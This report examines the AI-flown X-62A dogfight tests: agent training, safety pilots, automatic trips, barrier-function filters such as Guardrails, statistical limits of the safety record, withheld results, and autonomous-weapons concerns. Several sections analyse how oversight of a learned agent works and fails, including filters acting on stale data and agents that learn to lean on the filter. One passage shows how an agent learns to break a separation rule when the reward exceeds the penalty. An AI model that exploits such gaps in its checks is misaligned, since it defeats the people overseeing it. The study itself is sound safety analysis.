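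Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified scenarios that varied randomly from one run to the next. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the team hoped the real jet's behavior would fall within that variation. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated missions and training that took hours. The best agents moved on to increasingly realistic simulators. In the last of these, students sat in the cockpit and watched the maneuvers they expected to experience in the air.

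At least five agents flew on about six flights in the fall of 2025. After takeoff, the crew chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed a button. The agent then controlled the jet until it dodged the simulated missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, an average of about 17 per flight and at most about 20 per agent.

Most of the agent's maneuvers, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling, looked familiar to the pilots, but some did not. Once, when the jet had to turn left, the agent banked right and pushed, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. This turned the jet left with its belly on the inside, the reverse of a normal turn. Wang and the pilot floated out of their seats under negative g as the turn became a dive. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating". The agent may have used the same maneuver in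 simulation, where nobody was aboard to feel it, so this doesn't prove that it behaved differently in the real jet.

Defense One (2026) reported that the onboard AI detected the missile and evaded it without the pilot's control. The missile existed only in software, so the flights tested maneuvering but not detection. OJ Sanchez, who runs Skunk Works, said the aircraft responded in a way that would "keep the pilot alive". The participants who spoke to Aerospace America were more cautious, saying that some of the missiles were impossible to evade and that the project wasn't focused on whether the agents survived. All of them agreed that the agents' skills had carried over to the real jet, but they were judging their own project.

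During Have Remy, Lockheed Martin's engineers also recreated in simulation what an agent had done in the air, so they could look for the cause of its behavior, change the agent and test the new version within hours. A fault that appears in the air but not in the simulator suggests that the simulator is wrong. If it appears in both, the engineers can study it repeatedly on the ground. The company also developed algorithms that measure how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance, but its announcement doesn't include the measurements. The Aviationist found it unclear from the announcement whether the team went through the whole cycle of training and flying once or many times.

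## Safety pilots, automatic limits and build-up in flight

ACE's teams could rewrite an agent overnight because they didn't rely on the agent alone to keep a flight safe. James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, says in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that the X-62A can be used to test immature software that "may perform poorly", and that the aircraft and its crew are "never really at risk". For a jet that flew mock combat against another crewed jet, this depends on how well five protections work.

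| Protection | What it watches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Limits learned in training | The state of the fight, as the agent receives it | Steers the agent away from unsafe commands |
| Training rules | Altitude and distance to the other jet | Set the point at which the fight must stop |
| Safety trips | More than 200 limits on the jet | Disengage the agent, stabilize the jet and hand it to the safety pilot |
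| Safety pilot | Whatever a person in the cockpit can see and feel | Disengages the agent and flies the jet |
| Call to stop | The whole fight, from both jets and the ground | Ends the fight for everyone |

### Limits learned in training

The Defense Department's summary of the program, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, credits the team with new methods to "train and test AI agent compliance" with safety requirements, but doesn't describe the methods. Agents had to stay within the jet's flight limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, follow the rules of practice combat, and shoot only with a clear line of fire. The summary says the team worked "in advance of formal verification methods", so nobody had proved mathematically that the agents would comply.

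*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) shows how developers can train such limits into an agent. The paper, written mostly by researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory and its contractors, analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed jet. It suggests ending a training run whenever the simulated jet crosses one of the real jet's safety limits. The network would also learn softer limits, such as closing at less than 10 feet per second when it is 100 to 300 feet from the other jet.

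The weakness of this approach is that an agent learns to break a rule if doing so gains more points than the penalty takes away. In a made-up example, an agent earns 10 points for a kill and loses 5 for passing within 1,000 feet of its opponent. If passing that close raises its chance of a kill from 30 to 90 percent, it gains 6 points on average and loses 5, so training teaches it to break the rule. A much larger penalty fixes that, but it may also teach the agent to stay away from the fight. As with everything an agent learns, good behavior in training doesn't guarantee good behavior in a new situation.

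These limits also changed the kind of fighting the flights tested. Heron's agent won the AlphaDogfight Trials with head-on attacks that sometimes brought it within 100 feet of its opponent. An agent that has learned to keep its distance can't fight that way, so its results in the X-62A are weak evidence of how the AlphaDogfight winner would have done in a real jet.

### Training rules and the call to stop

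Shield AI's "knock-it-off" criteria for the X-62A included dropping below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The Air Force's training rules require only 500 feet between jets in practice combat. "Knock it off" is the radio call that ends a practice fight. Anyone taking part can make it, and the pilots then stop maneuvering against each other and move apart.

People on the ground can also end a test. In the plan that Hobbs and colleagues analyzed, a test conductor watches data from the aircraft and can speak to the pilots, and the ground station staff and both crews all have the authority to stop. For ACE, Johns Hopkins APL built the training rules into the software framework that connected the parts of the test, and made sure that the pilots and the ground team could follow what was happening.

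Stopping a fight by radio call can fail if the radio drops out, nobody notices the problem, or the call comes too late. A person also has to act on the call, because the agent doesn't receive it. On the X-62A, the safety pilot presumably had to disengage the agent to stop the fight.

The altitude limit leaves people enough time for all this, even in an extreme case. Suppose an agent crosses 10,000 feet in a vertical dive at 600 miles per hour, or 880 feet per second. If the safety pilot takes two seconds to react and take over, the jet falls another 1,760 feet. Pulling out at $n$ g and constant speed $v$ then costs

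$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n}{n-1},$$

which is about 5,400 feet at 5 g. The jet levels off a little over 7,100 feet below the limit. The desert floor at Edwards lies about 2,300 feet above sea level, so the pilot would still clear it by roughly 600 feet if the 10,000 feet were measured from sea level, and by much more if they were measured from the ground.

Valpiani told The Debrief that the agents did not violate the training rules in the test campaign, which is better than the "near-zero safety violations" that Shield AI set as a priority. But he commanded the school that ran the flights, and his statement doesn't show how close the agents came to the limits. An agent that often came within 1,050 feet would have no more violations than one that always stayed 3,000 feet away.

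### Safety trips

An automatic safety trip serves as a backup in case the pilots don't intervene. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits and was proven in the late 1990s, when the jet was still called the NF-16D. The recent upgrade did not change it. When the jet approaches a limit, the trip disengages the experimental controls, stabilizes the jet and hands control to the safety pilot.

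Hobbs and colleagues list examples of what such a system may monitor:

- how far and how fast the elevator, ailerons and rudder move
- the angle at which the air meets the wing, and any sideways slip
- the g-force, both vertical and sideways
- airspeed, roll angle and roll rate

The limits on these quantities are tighter than those of an ordinary F-16, so a jet that trips one is still flying in conditions an F-16 can handle. This gives the safety pilot some room to recover.

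Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot for ACE. He told The Air Current that after a trip, "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things look as if they are still going wrong and then slowly improve. A trip removes the agent's commands at once, but a jet that was rolling toward the ground nose-down is still nose-down a moment later. Gray called this "disconcerting", but he also said that the trips protect the jet "very, very well". He said the team left the trips alone because it was handing the jet to "completely unproven robots".

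Gray added that the school rated all of these flight tests as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. This is a more modest claim than Valpiani's, since normal F-16 flying involves some danger. Valpiani told The Debrief that the X-62A's safety features had let his team accept "elevated technical risk". This is consistent with Gray's low-risk rating if technical risk means the chance that the software flies badly, not the chance that somebody gets hurt.

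Hobbs and colleagues describe the trips as monitoring the condition of the aircraft itself, leaving collisions and the edge of the test area to other protections. A jet flying smoothly and level toward another jet breaks none of the limits listed above. Wrong sensor data could also prevent a necessary trip or cause an unnecessary one.

A trip also prevents engineers from seeing whether an agent that pulled too hard would have eased off a moment later or lost control of the jet. An agent that regularly relied on the trips could fly the X-62A without an accident and still be unfit for an aircraft without them.

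### Safety pilots

Besides being ready to take over, the safety pilot in the Have Leash plan flies to the test area, handles the jet between test points, and watches for violations of the softer limits that no automatic system enforces. A second person aboard selects each test point and turns the software on and off. The X-62A's safety pilots could disengage an agent independently of the agent's own software, as Kohler writes, and they never had to do so during the dogfights. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that neither Frank Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during Kendall's flight in May 2024.

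Kohler's statement is encouraging, but it covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights, and only the pilots' use of the switch. He doesn't say how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent. After such a trip, the safety pilot would have been flying without having pressed the switch.

Whether a pilot "had to" intervene is also a matter of judgment, since a nervous pilot will take over earlier than a relaxed one. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, Joslin says that flight testers have no standard way to record interventions. A tester may add a comment to a safety form or only talk about it at the bar. He proposes a scale like the one test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles, in which a series of yes-or-no questions leads to a number. He tried it on voluntary reports to NASA because companies don't release their flight-test reports. With such a scale, the Air Force could have published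 how often its safety pilots were uneasy, as well as whether they took over.

Safety pilots can fail in ways that the software can make worse. Hobbs and colleagues list overload, disorientation, distraction by what the software is doing, and loss of consciousness from high g. A pilot who moves the stick knows when the g is coming and can tense up for it, while a safety pilot may get less warning. The automatic trips matter most when the safety pilot loses consciousness, because they can still disengage the agent, although someone has to fly the jet afterward.

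### The build-up of September 2023

Flight testers also limit the danger by choosing the order of the tests. ACE's agents fought simulated opponents in the air before they met a crewed jet, so they could not collide with the opponent in those early tests. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, in which the other aircraft is first a computer simulation, then a ground simulator with a person in it, and finally a real jet. They also recommend testing the protective software with a simple scripted controller before connecting a neural network to it.

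When the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, the team built up in three steps. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, described them as "first defensive, then offensive, then high aspect nose-to-nose engagements". She said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in the nose-to-nose fights.

She didn't explain the order, but the geometry may be the reason. In a defensive start, the crewed F-16 is behind the X-62A, so its pilot largely controls how quickly the distance shrinks. In an offensive start, the agent controls the approach, but both jets fly in roughly the same direction. If the agent closes at 150 feet per second, it takes more than 13 seconds to go from 3,000 feet to the 1,000-foot limit. When the jets fly nose to nose, their speeds add up and they cover the same distance in 1.1 seconds.

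Build-up works best when the aircraft stays the same from one step to the next, but the agents flying it often changed. Shield AI told The Aviationist (*AI Agents in Action*, 2024) that in one four-week period the teams changed more than 30,000 lines of flight-critical software and up to 8 million network parameters per agent. Even an agent with frozen weights may do well with an opponent behind it and behave oddly with one in front. The sequence therefore gave better evidence about what stayed the same, such as the data links, the procedures and the crews' teamwork, than about the agents.

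The F-16's human pilot also helped keep the flights safe by following the training rules, and could turn away from a pass that looked too close. Search notes that the X-62A doesn't face non-cooperative adversaries. Such an opponent would have no reason to stay 1,000 feet away.

### One second to react

Karlen's figure of 1,200 miles per hour makes most sense as the closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600. That is 1,760 feet per second, so two jets pointing straight at each other from 2,000 feet would meet after

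$$T = \frac{2000}{1760} \approx 1.1 \text{ seconds}.$$

The X-62A and the F-16 may never have been on such a course, since they probably passed each other 2,000 feet apart. But a safety pilot has to be ready for an agent to turn suddenly toward the other jet, so it matters what a person could do in that time.

Kendall said in a talk about air combat that the best pilot takes "a few tenths of a second to do something". A safety pilot has to notice the problem, decide that the agent won't fix it, and press the switch. Say that this takes half a second in total, which is optimistic. If the pilot then pulls up at $n$ g from level flight, the jet rises above its old path by

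$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}(n-1)\,g\,(T - t_r)^2,$$

where $t_r$ is the reaction time. At 5 g, this comes to about 26 feet, less than the wingspan of an F-16. The real figure would be lower, because the g takes a fraction of a second to build up. If the pilot needs a full second, the jet rises by about one foot.

The pilot needs about four seconds after reacting to open up the required 1,000 feet by pulling 5 g. Including reaction time, the jets together cover some 7,800 feet in four and a half seconds, so the pilot would have to act when they are still a mile and a half apart. At that distance, a pass that will be too close looks a lot like one that won't, so the pilot has to predict the problem rather than react to it. If the F-16's pilot turned away at the same moment, the distance would drop to a little over a mile.

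Two jets flying head-on 1,000 feet apart will meet in 0.6 seconds, too soon for a call to stop to prevent a collision. The 1,000-foot limit therefore works differently from the altitude limit. It is useful for planning the pass and for ending the fight afterward if something went wrong.

Something other than the safety pilot had to keep the jets apart in the last mile. The safety trips probably wouldn't have helped, since they mainly monitor the jet's own motion. That leaves the planned starting positions, the F-16 pilot's judgment and the agent. An agent that issues ten commands per second can issue 11 in 1.1 seconds, so it can at least keep correcting its path. The tenths of a second a human needs to react, which Kendall considers decisive in combat ("if a human being is in the loop, you will lose"), also make a human slow as a safeguard.

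In the closest part of the fight, the agent's own collision avoidance was one of the safeguards. The fights tested it under real conditions, even though a safety pilot could take over.

During Have Raider, an earlier project in which conventional software flew the jet into formation, the X-62A had an automatic system designed to prevent midair collisions. But according to Hobbs and colleagues, the system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot remained the main protection against a collision. Neither Kohler nor Shield AI mentions such a system in the September 2023 fights.

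### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is software that monitors an aircraft in flight and intervenes when the main controller is about to do something unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues see it as the practical way to use neural networks in full-size aircraft. They write that proving safety by testing alone might take hundreds of billions of hours, although the study they cite is about how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive. With run-time assurance, engineers have to verify only the much simpler program that checks the network, and don't have to understand the network itself.

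The safety trips, for example, use switching, in which the agent has full control until the jet reaches a limit and then has none. This ends the test point and is a crude way to protect a jet that is supposed to fight near its limits. A filter is gentler because it changes the agent's command only if the command would take the jet out of a set of safe states, and then by as little as possible.

Engineers describe the safe states with a function $h$ that is positive when the jet is safe and zero at the limit. For a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, $h$ could be $d - 1000$, where $d$ is the distance in feet. If $x$ is the state of the aircraft and $u$ a command, $h$ is a control barrier function when some command always satisfies

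$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is how quickly the margin changes under that command. The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and grows with $h$. The inequality therefore allows the margin to shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all at the limit. A jet that starts safe and always satisfies the inequality stays safe.

The filter then solves a small optimization problem for each command:

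$$u = \arg\min_{u}\,\lVert u - u_{\text{agent}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

If the agent's command $u_{\text{agent}}$ satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it picks the nearest command that does.

If $\alpha(h) = h/20$ and the agent can set its closing speed directly, the inequality limits that speed to $(d-1000)/20$, because $h$ falls at exactly the closing speed. The jet may close at up to 100 feet per second at 3,000 feet, but only 25 at 1,500 feet. At 3,000 feet, the filter leaves a command of 80 feet per second unchanged and reduces a command of 150 to 100. Shield AI's pilots had suggested a rule of this kind, and the company's engineers put it into the agent's training. An agent trained on the rule will usually follow it, but a filter applies it to every command.

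Separation limits are hard to enforce because a real jet can't set its closing speed directly. A jet that closes at 400 feet per second and can reduce that speed by 32 feet per second every second needs 2,500 feet to stop closing. At 3,000 feet it is still outside the 1,000-foot limit, but it will break the limit even if it starts slowing down immediately. The safe set must exclude such states, so it is smaller than the set of states that meet the limits.

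In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) studied how to keep an aircraft clear of both another aircraft and the edge of its permitted airspace, called a geofence. The controls affect these distances only indirectly, because a pilot has to roll and pitch before the jet changes course. The researchers therefore built barrier functions that also account for the aircraft's motion, and compared three ways of doing so. Some versions left part of the controls unused, so the researchers recommend choosing a function that makes the aircraft accelerate, pitch and roll to stay safe.

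Their method worked in simulation, but its guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command. If the filter commands 12 g and the jet can pull only 9, the proof no longer holds. This matters in a nose-to-nose pass, where the jet's limits determine whether it can avoid a collision. Molnar and colleagues tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable and left a formal solution for later.

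A filter also depends on knowing where the other aircraft is. At a closing speed of 1,760 feet per second, a position that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by about 350 feet, more than a third of the required separation. Hobbs and colleagues list lost data and GPS failures among the hazards. In their design, the network and the filter receive the same position reports, so one bad report could make both act on a wrong position. They want each aircraft to check the reports for plausibility, and control to pass automatically to the safety pilot if the filter fails, since the pilot can still look outside for the other aircraft.

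### Guardrails on the X-62A

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew run-time assurance software called Guardrails on the X-62A. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew the jet in every test, and Guardrails adjusted the pilot's commands.

Guardrails avoids the optimization problem by always keeping an escape ready, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

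1. It predicts the path the jet would take if it started the escape turn now.
2. It finds the smallest safety margin $h$ along that path, and checks that the jet could complete the turn.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the command for the escape turn.

The mixture is

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{escape}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}.$$

With $\beta$ set to 1, a margin of 3 gives the escape turn a weight of 5 percent, a margin of 0.7 gives it about half, and a margin of zero gives it full control. The pilot gradually loses influence as the margin shrinks, and regains it by turning away.

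The team flew 14 test points on five flights between September 9 and 20. On several of them the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

- Pulling hard on the stick while Guardrails held the jet between 0.2 and 4 g.
- Trying to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700.
- Flying at a geofence, and rolling toward it again after Guardrails had turned the jet parallel to it.
- Approaching the geofence and the altitude floor at the same time, in some tests with the g limit as well.

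Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails passed all 14. Apart from the slight overshoots in g, the jet stayed within its limits. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. Guardrails also began to intervene fairly far from the floor, which left some usable airspace out of reach. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which the software couldn't correct because it didn't control the throttle.

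Fourteen successes in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of almost one in five. That calculation treats the tests as independent samples, but a team that builds up carefully doesn't choose its tests at random. The repeated attempts to break the limits are better evidence than the number of successes, because a pilot who knows where the limits are can test them deliberately.

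A learned agent would test the approach differently from a human pilot, because it might change its commands many times a second or find combinations of roll and g that no pilot would try. The mathematics does not require the commands to come from a person, so the approach should still work if the simplified model describes the jet well enough during violent maneuvers. The model leaves out the angle of attack, which is large in a hard turn.

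An agent could also learn to depend on the filter. If Guardrails always turns the jet away from the edge in training, the agent never experiences the consequences of flying toward it and may not learn to stay away. Hobbs and colleagues planned to test this by flying networks trained with and without a filter. Either way, a clean flight would reflect both the agent and the filter, and engineers would have to count the filter's interventions to know how much the agent contributed.

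Guardrails did not protect against collisions with nearby aircraft, the hazard that leaves a safety pilot the least time to react. Singletary and colleagues list this protection as future work. It would need an escape maneuver that gets away from another moving jet and a safety margin based on the distance between the two.

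## The 2023 and 2024 flights against crewed F-16s

The X-62A made 21 flights for ACE in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023. In the first period, ACE's agents flew only against simulated opponents. They flew against a crewed F-16 only in the last period, in a series of trials over about two weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

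The agents changed even during a day's flying. James Valpiani told reporters that engineers could upload new software while the X-62A waited at the runway, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air between fights (Defense One, *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024).

DARPA called the September fights the first in-air tests of AI algorithms flying an F-16 against a human-piloted F-16 within visual range. The wording is narrow, perhaps on purpose. The aviation magazine FLYING mentions a reported Chinese fight in March 2023 between an AI-flown aircraft and one controlled by a person on the ground. Associated Press reporter Tara Copp saw no indication that China had found a way to test outside a simulator. DARPA's claim holds even if the Chinese fight took place, because no one was aboard the Chinese aircraft.

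The public learned of the fights on April 17, 2024, seven months after they took place. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, had already hinted at results in December 2023. He told a conference that DARPA had just briefed him on tests of "manned versus unmanned combat" between fighters, and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop. He didn't say whether he meant the flights or simulated fights. His qualification about the test's structure matters because an agent that always starts behind its opponent should win routinely.

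Kendall attributed the AI's wins to its reaction time, which he put at a microsecond. One of the two best AlphaDogfight agents issued a command every tenth of a second and the other every fiftieth, so their edge over a pilot was far smaller than a microsecond reaction time would give. The jet also takes time to respond.

### What DARPA and the Air Force disclosed

The published results concern safety. In DARPA's video, which The War Zone quotes, a speaker says there were "no violations of the training rules" in "this test campaign", which may mean all 21 flights or only the last test period. Kohler reports that no safety pilot had to use the disengage switch, but this covers only the dogfights.

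Valpiani told reporters that trusting an agent meant trusting it to achieve the objectives of a dogfight while complying with the safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn. Officials were definite about the norms but said only that the agents "performed well" on the objectives. Valpiani also said that the agents sometimes behaved in ways the testers didn't expect, but he gave no examples.

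Dogfight training can be deadly, so it matters that the agents flew 21 flights without breaking the training rules. That record is impressive if human pilots break the rules every few flights, but expected if they almost never do. DARPA's video includes figures on accidents and deaths in F-16 and F/A-18 dogfight training between 2000 and 2016, but these don't show how often pilots break the rules, because most violations presumably end without an accident.

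### What zero violations in 21 flights supports

Suppose that the "campaign" covered all 21 flights, that each flight had the same chance $p$ of a violation, and that the flights were independent. The chance of a clean campaign is then $(1-p)^{21}$, and setting it to 5 percent gives the highest rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^{21} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.13.$$

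So agents that broke a rule on 13 percent of their flights could still have produced this record of 21 clean flights. Agents that broke one on half their flights would have had about a one in two million chance of doing so, which rules out routine violations. To show a rate below one flight in 100, the team would have needed 299 clean flights in a row.

Only flights against a real jet can test whether an agent keeps its distance from one, and DARPA did not say how many there were. If there were six, a hypothetical number, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 39 percent.

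Counting fights instead of flights makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With ten fights per flight, the agents flew 210 fights without a violation, which puts the upper limit on the chance of a violation at 1.4 percent per fight. Over ten fights, that adds up to 13 percent per flight, the same limit that counting flights gives.

Engineers also reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so there was no single $p$. If the version on flight $i$ had its own rate $p_i$, the chance of a clean campaign is

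$$\prod_{i=1}^{21}(1-p_i) \;\le\; (1-\bar p)^{21},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the rates. The 13 percent limit therefore still applies to the average, but it says little about any one version. Imagine that 20 flights used perfect agents and one used an agent that breaks the rules half the time. The campaign would come out clean in one case out of two. A version that flew only once, and cleanly, could have a violation rate as high as 95 percent and still be compatible with its record.

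Simulation narrows this down somewhat, because the teams tested new versions on the ground first, but it doesn't help with faults that appear only in the air. Hefron told reporters that gaps remained between simulated and real tests.

### What officials withheld

| Question about the September 2023 fights | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who won? | Withheld for "national security reasons" |
| How many fights were there? | A series, over about two weeks |
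| What counted as a kill? | A hit with a simulated weapon, without details of its range or accuracy |
| Whose agents flew? | Several developers worked on ACE; no official named the one in control |
| Who flew the F-16? | A human pilot, without name or flying hours |

Hefron told reporters that classification kept him from discussing the outcome, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). He also argued that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing, which was meant to establish a way to test such agents safely.

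He has a point about the score, because the total would depend partly on the test plan. An agent that wins 80 percent of the fights it starts on the offensive and 20 percent of those it starts on the defensive would win 13 of 20 fights if it had 15 offensive starts and five defensive ones. With those numbers reversed, it would win seven. A team that is building up cautiously picks its starts for safety. But a table of wins by starting position would have solved this, and DARPA published far more detailed scores from the AlphaDogfight Trials.

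There may be good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed score would show a rival air force how well the American software fights and in which positions it is weak. But outsiders can't tell whether a score is secret because it is good or because it is embarrassing. The secrecy also had limits, since Kendall publicly judged the agents' next well-known fights less than three weeks after Hefron's briefing.

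It is only partly known whose agents flew. Shield AI, Heron's successor, told The Aviationist that DARPA starts with three or four companies and drops some based on technical performance. It said it was the only AI company DARPA kept for ACE's final phase, but didn't say when that phase began. In a later account of its own work, Shield AI described the X-62A flying offensive and defensive maneuvers against a crewed F-16, so its agents probably flew at least some of the September fights. Johns Hopkins APL says its algorithms also commanded the X-62A in the lead-up to Kendall's May 2024 flight.

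Later disclosures covered the methods more than the results. In 2024, Shield AI told The Aviationist that it could not go into more detail about the agents on the X-62A. In 2025, it published its criteria for letting an agent fly and described the agent that closed in too aggressively for gun shots. When DARPA announced the first VENOM flights in July 2026, it summed up the X-62A's record by writing that the jet "proved an AI agent could autonomously pilot a fighter jet in a dogfight", which would be true even if the agent had lost every fight.

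### Win rates without data

Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder and president, made the strongest claim about performance, telling The War Zone in April 2024 that "we win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot", which he called superhuman. He didn't specify the opponent, the number of fights, the starting positions or whether the fights took place in the air.

The fights behind the company's win rate of at least 99.9 percent almost certainly took place in simulation. Showing such a rate at 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 wins in a row. If the X-62A flew a dozen fights on each of its 21 flights, the total would be about 250, shared among several developers. The company could easily measure such a rate in simulation, but it means little without knowing who the opponents were. The company's own criteria for letting an agent fly required much less.

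Copp (2024) also wrote in a press report, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against...*, that some versions of the AI on the X-62A "are already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". She didn't attribute this to anyone or give a score, so the claim would be true even if a version had won only one fight out of four.

A few days later, FLYING made a stronger claim without new evidence, writing that the X-62A had advanced "to the point that it can actually defeat human pilots". It also changed Copp's "about two dozen" similar flights since September 2023 to "a few dozen". Copp's figure is close to the 21 flights that the X-62A made up to and including September 2023, so she may have been counting those, although DARPA did say that the flights continued in 2024.

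### Kendall's flight

On May 2, 2024, Kendall flew in the X-62A. In April he had told a Senate subcommittee that he would fly with a pilot who, like him, "will just be watching". ACE's partners began preparing that month. APL, whose software connects each team's agent to the jet, ran tests, checked how the software handled the safety and training rules, and looked for problems. The Associated Press and NBC watched the flight on condition that they report nothing until it was over.

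According to Task & Purpose, Kendall was 75 and a former Army officer. He sat in the front seat, with the safety pilot behind him. The flight lasted about an hour and included 10 or 12 set-ups against a crewed F-16. In each, Kendall pressed a button on his stick to hand control to an agent, which tried to reach a position for a simulated shot with a short-range missile or the gun (DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024)). He saw three versions of the software.

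Copp reports speeds of more than 550 miles per hour, loads of 5 g, and a nearly nose-to-nose pass in which the jets came within 1,000 feet of each other. That is closer than the 2,000 feet officials gave for the September fights. Under Shield AI's criteria, a fight ends at 1,000 feet, though Air Force training rules allow 500 feet. The reported distance may be rounded, or the team may have been using the Air Force limit.

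The Air Force Test Center's statement that nobody aboard touched the controls can hardly cover everything from takeoff to landing, and probably refers to the test points. Brett Darcey of Shield AI said his company's agent wasn't necessarily built even to fly from one place to another. It was built to work out where the opponent was and how to position the jet for a safe and effective shot (Easley, 2024, *Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall*).

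Darcey also called the agent a direct descendant of the one that won the AlphaDogfight Trials. Shield AI had since split it into separate blocks that engineers can rearrange for other missions. He admitted that faults tend to appear where two blocks meet.

At one point the X-62A and the F-16 chased each other around a circle, each side trying to fly slightly better than the other and get into position to launch a missile (Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* (2024)). At 550 miles per hour and 5 g, a jet turns about 11 degrees per second and completes a circle in 32 seconds. A jet that turns half a degree per second faster gains 16 degrees on each lap, so small errors in speed or g gradually decide the fight.

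Kendall described the result six days later as "roughly an even fight". He said the F-16's pilot was very good and had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Air & Space Forces Magazine placed such pilots one step below the Air Force's top rating. Kendall thought the software would have done better against a less experienced pilot, which is plausible, but no such pilot flew that day. He also said the technology was "not quite ready yet".

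This is the most specific public statement about how the agents did against a person in a real jet, but it is vague. Kendall didn't say how many kills each side scored, and a fight can be even because nobody gets a shot. If he meant that the agents won six of 12 fights, their true win rate could be between about 21 and 79 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Spread over three versions, the 12 fights come to about four each, too few to rank the versions.

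Even so, his account is hard to reconcile with Tseng's figure. If a Shield AI agent won 99.9 percent of its fights against pilots like this one, it would have only about a 1 percent chance of losing any of a dozen fights. Most likely, the simulated opponents were weaker than the pilot Kendall saw, or the agents flew better in the simulator than in the jet.

### Why the ride is not performance evidence

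Copp writes that Kendall went to Edwards partly to publicly show confidence in AI's future role in air combat. The flight is good evidence of that confidence, because an accident that killed the Air Force secretary could have ended the program, so the people who approved the flight must have thought such an accident very unlikely. Valpiani had said beforehand that Kendall's plan to fly was a strong sign that the school's work fed into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program.

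However, the confidence was largely in the protections around the agent. With a safety pilot in the back seat and automatic safety trips on the jet, Kendall could have ridden just as safely with an agent that lost every fight. His safe return is evidence of how well the X-62A protects its crew, which it had been doing since the 1990s.

Kendall wasn't an independent judge either. He had said that ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, so he had already committed a great deal of money to this kind of software. The team that built and tested the agents also prepared the flight and knew for weeks that he was coming. This doesn't mean that he misreported what he saw. But an evaluator who wanted to measure the agents' performance would keep the software unchanged, choose the starting positions in advance, use several pilots and count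 the kills, and would not need the secretary aboard.

### Trusting the software with weapons

After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. "It's a security risk not to have it," he told Copp.

None of the fights Kendall saw in the air tested whether an agent can decide when to fire on another aircraft. Every fight had one opponent, which everyone knew to be the target, and Kendall started each one. The agent had to work out how to reach a firing position, but a pilot in a war also has to decide whether the other aircraft is hostile and whether the rules allow a shot. Shield AI told The Aviationist that its software focuses solely on maneuvering the aircraft and using weapons or other equipment at the right time, with information from the aircraft's systems and sensors. Such an agent relies on something or someone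 else to identify the target correctly.

Arms-control experts and humanitarian groups object to handing over this decision. Copp reports that they worry AI may one day drop bombs that kill people without further human consultation, and that they want tighter restrictions. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned of "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software" and called for an urgent political response by governments.

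FLYING cites a 2017 Army University Press report that raises two practical problems with autonomous weapons. Telling civilians from combatants is difficult even for people and will be very hard for these weapons. And when a machine picks the target, it is hard to say which person is to blame for a mistake. The first problem is worst in ground attacks and hardly comes up in a dogfight between two fighters, but the Air Force wants this software for much more than dogfights.

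Kendall responded to concerns about control by saying that there will always be human oversight when weapons are used. But in December 2023 he had said that people may supervise the AI, and "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". These statements are consistent only if the oversight comes before the fight, when a person chooses the target and sets the limits. The critics want a person who can still say no at the moment of firing, but by Kendall's account of air combat, that person would be too slow to make a difference.

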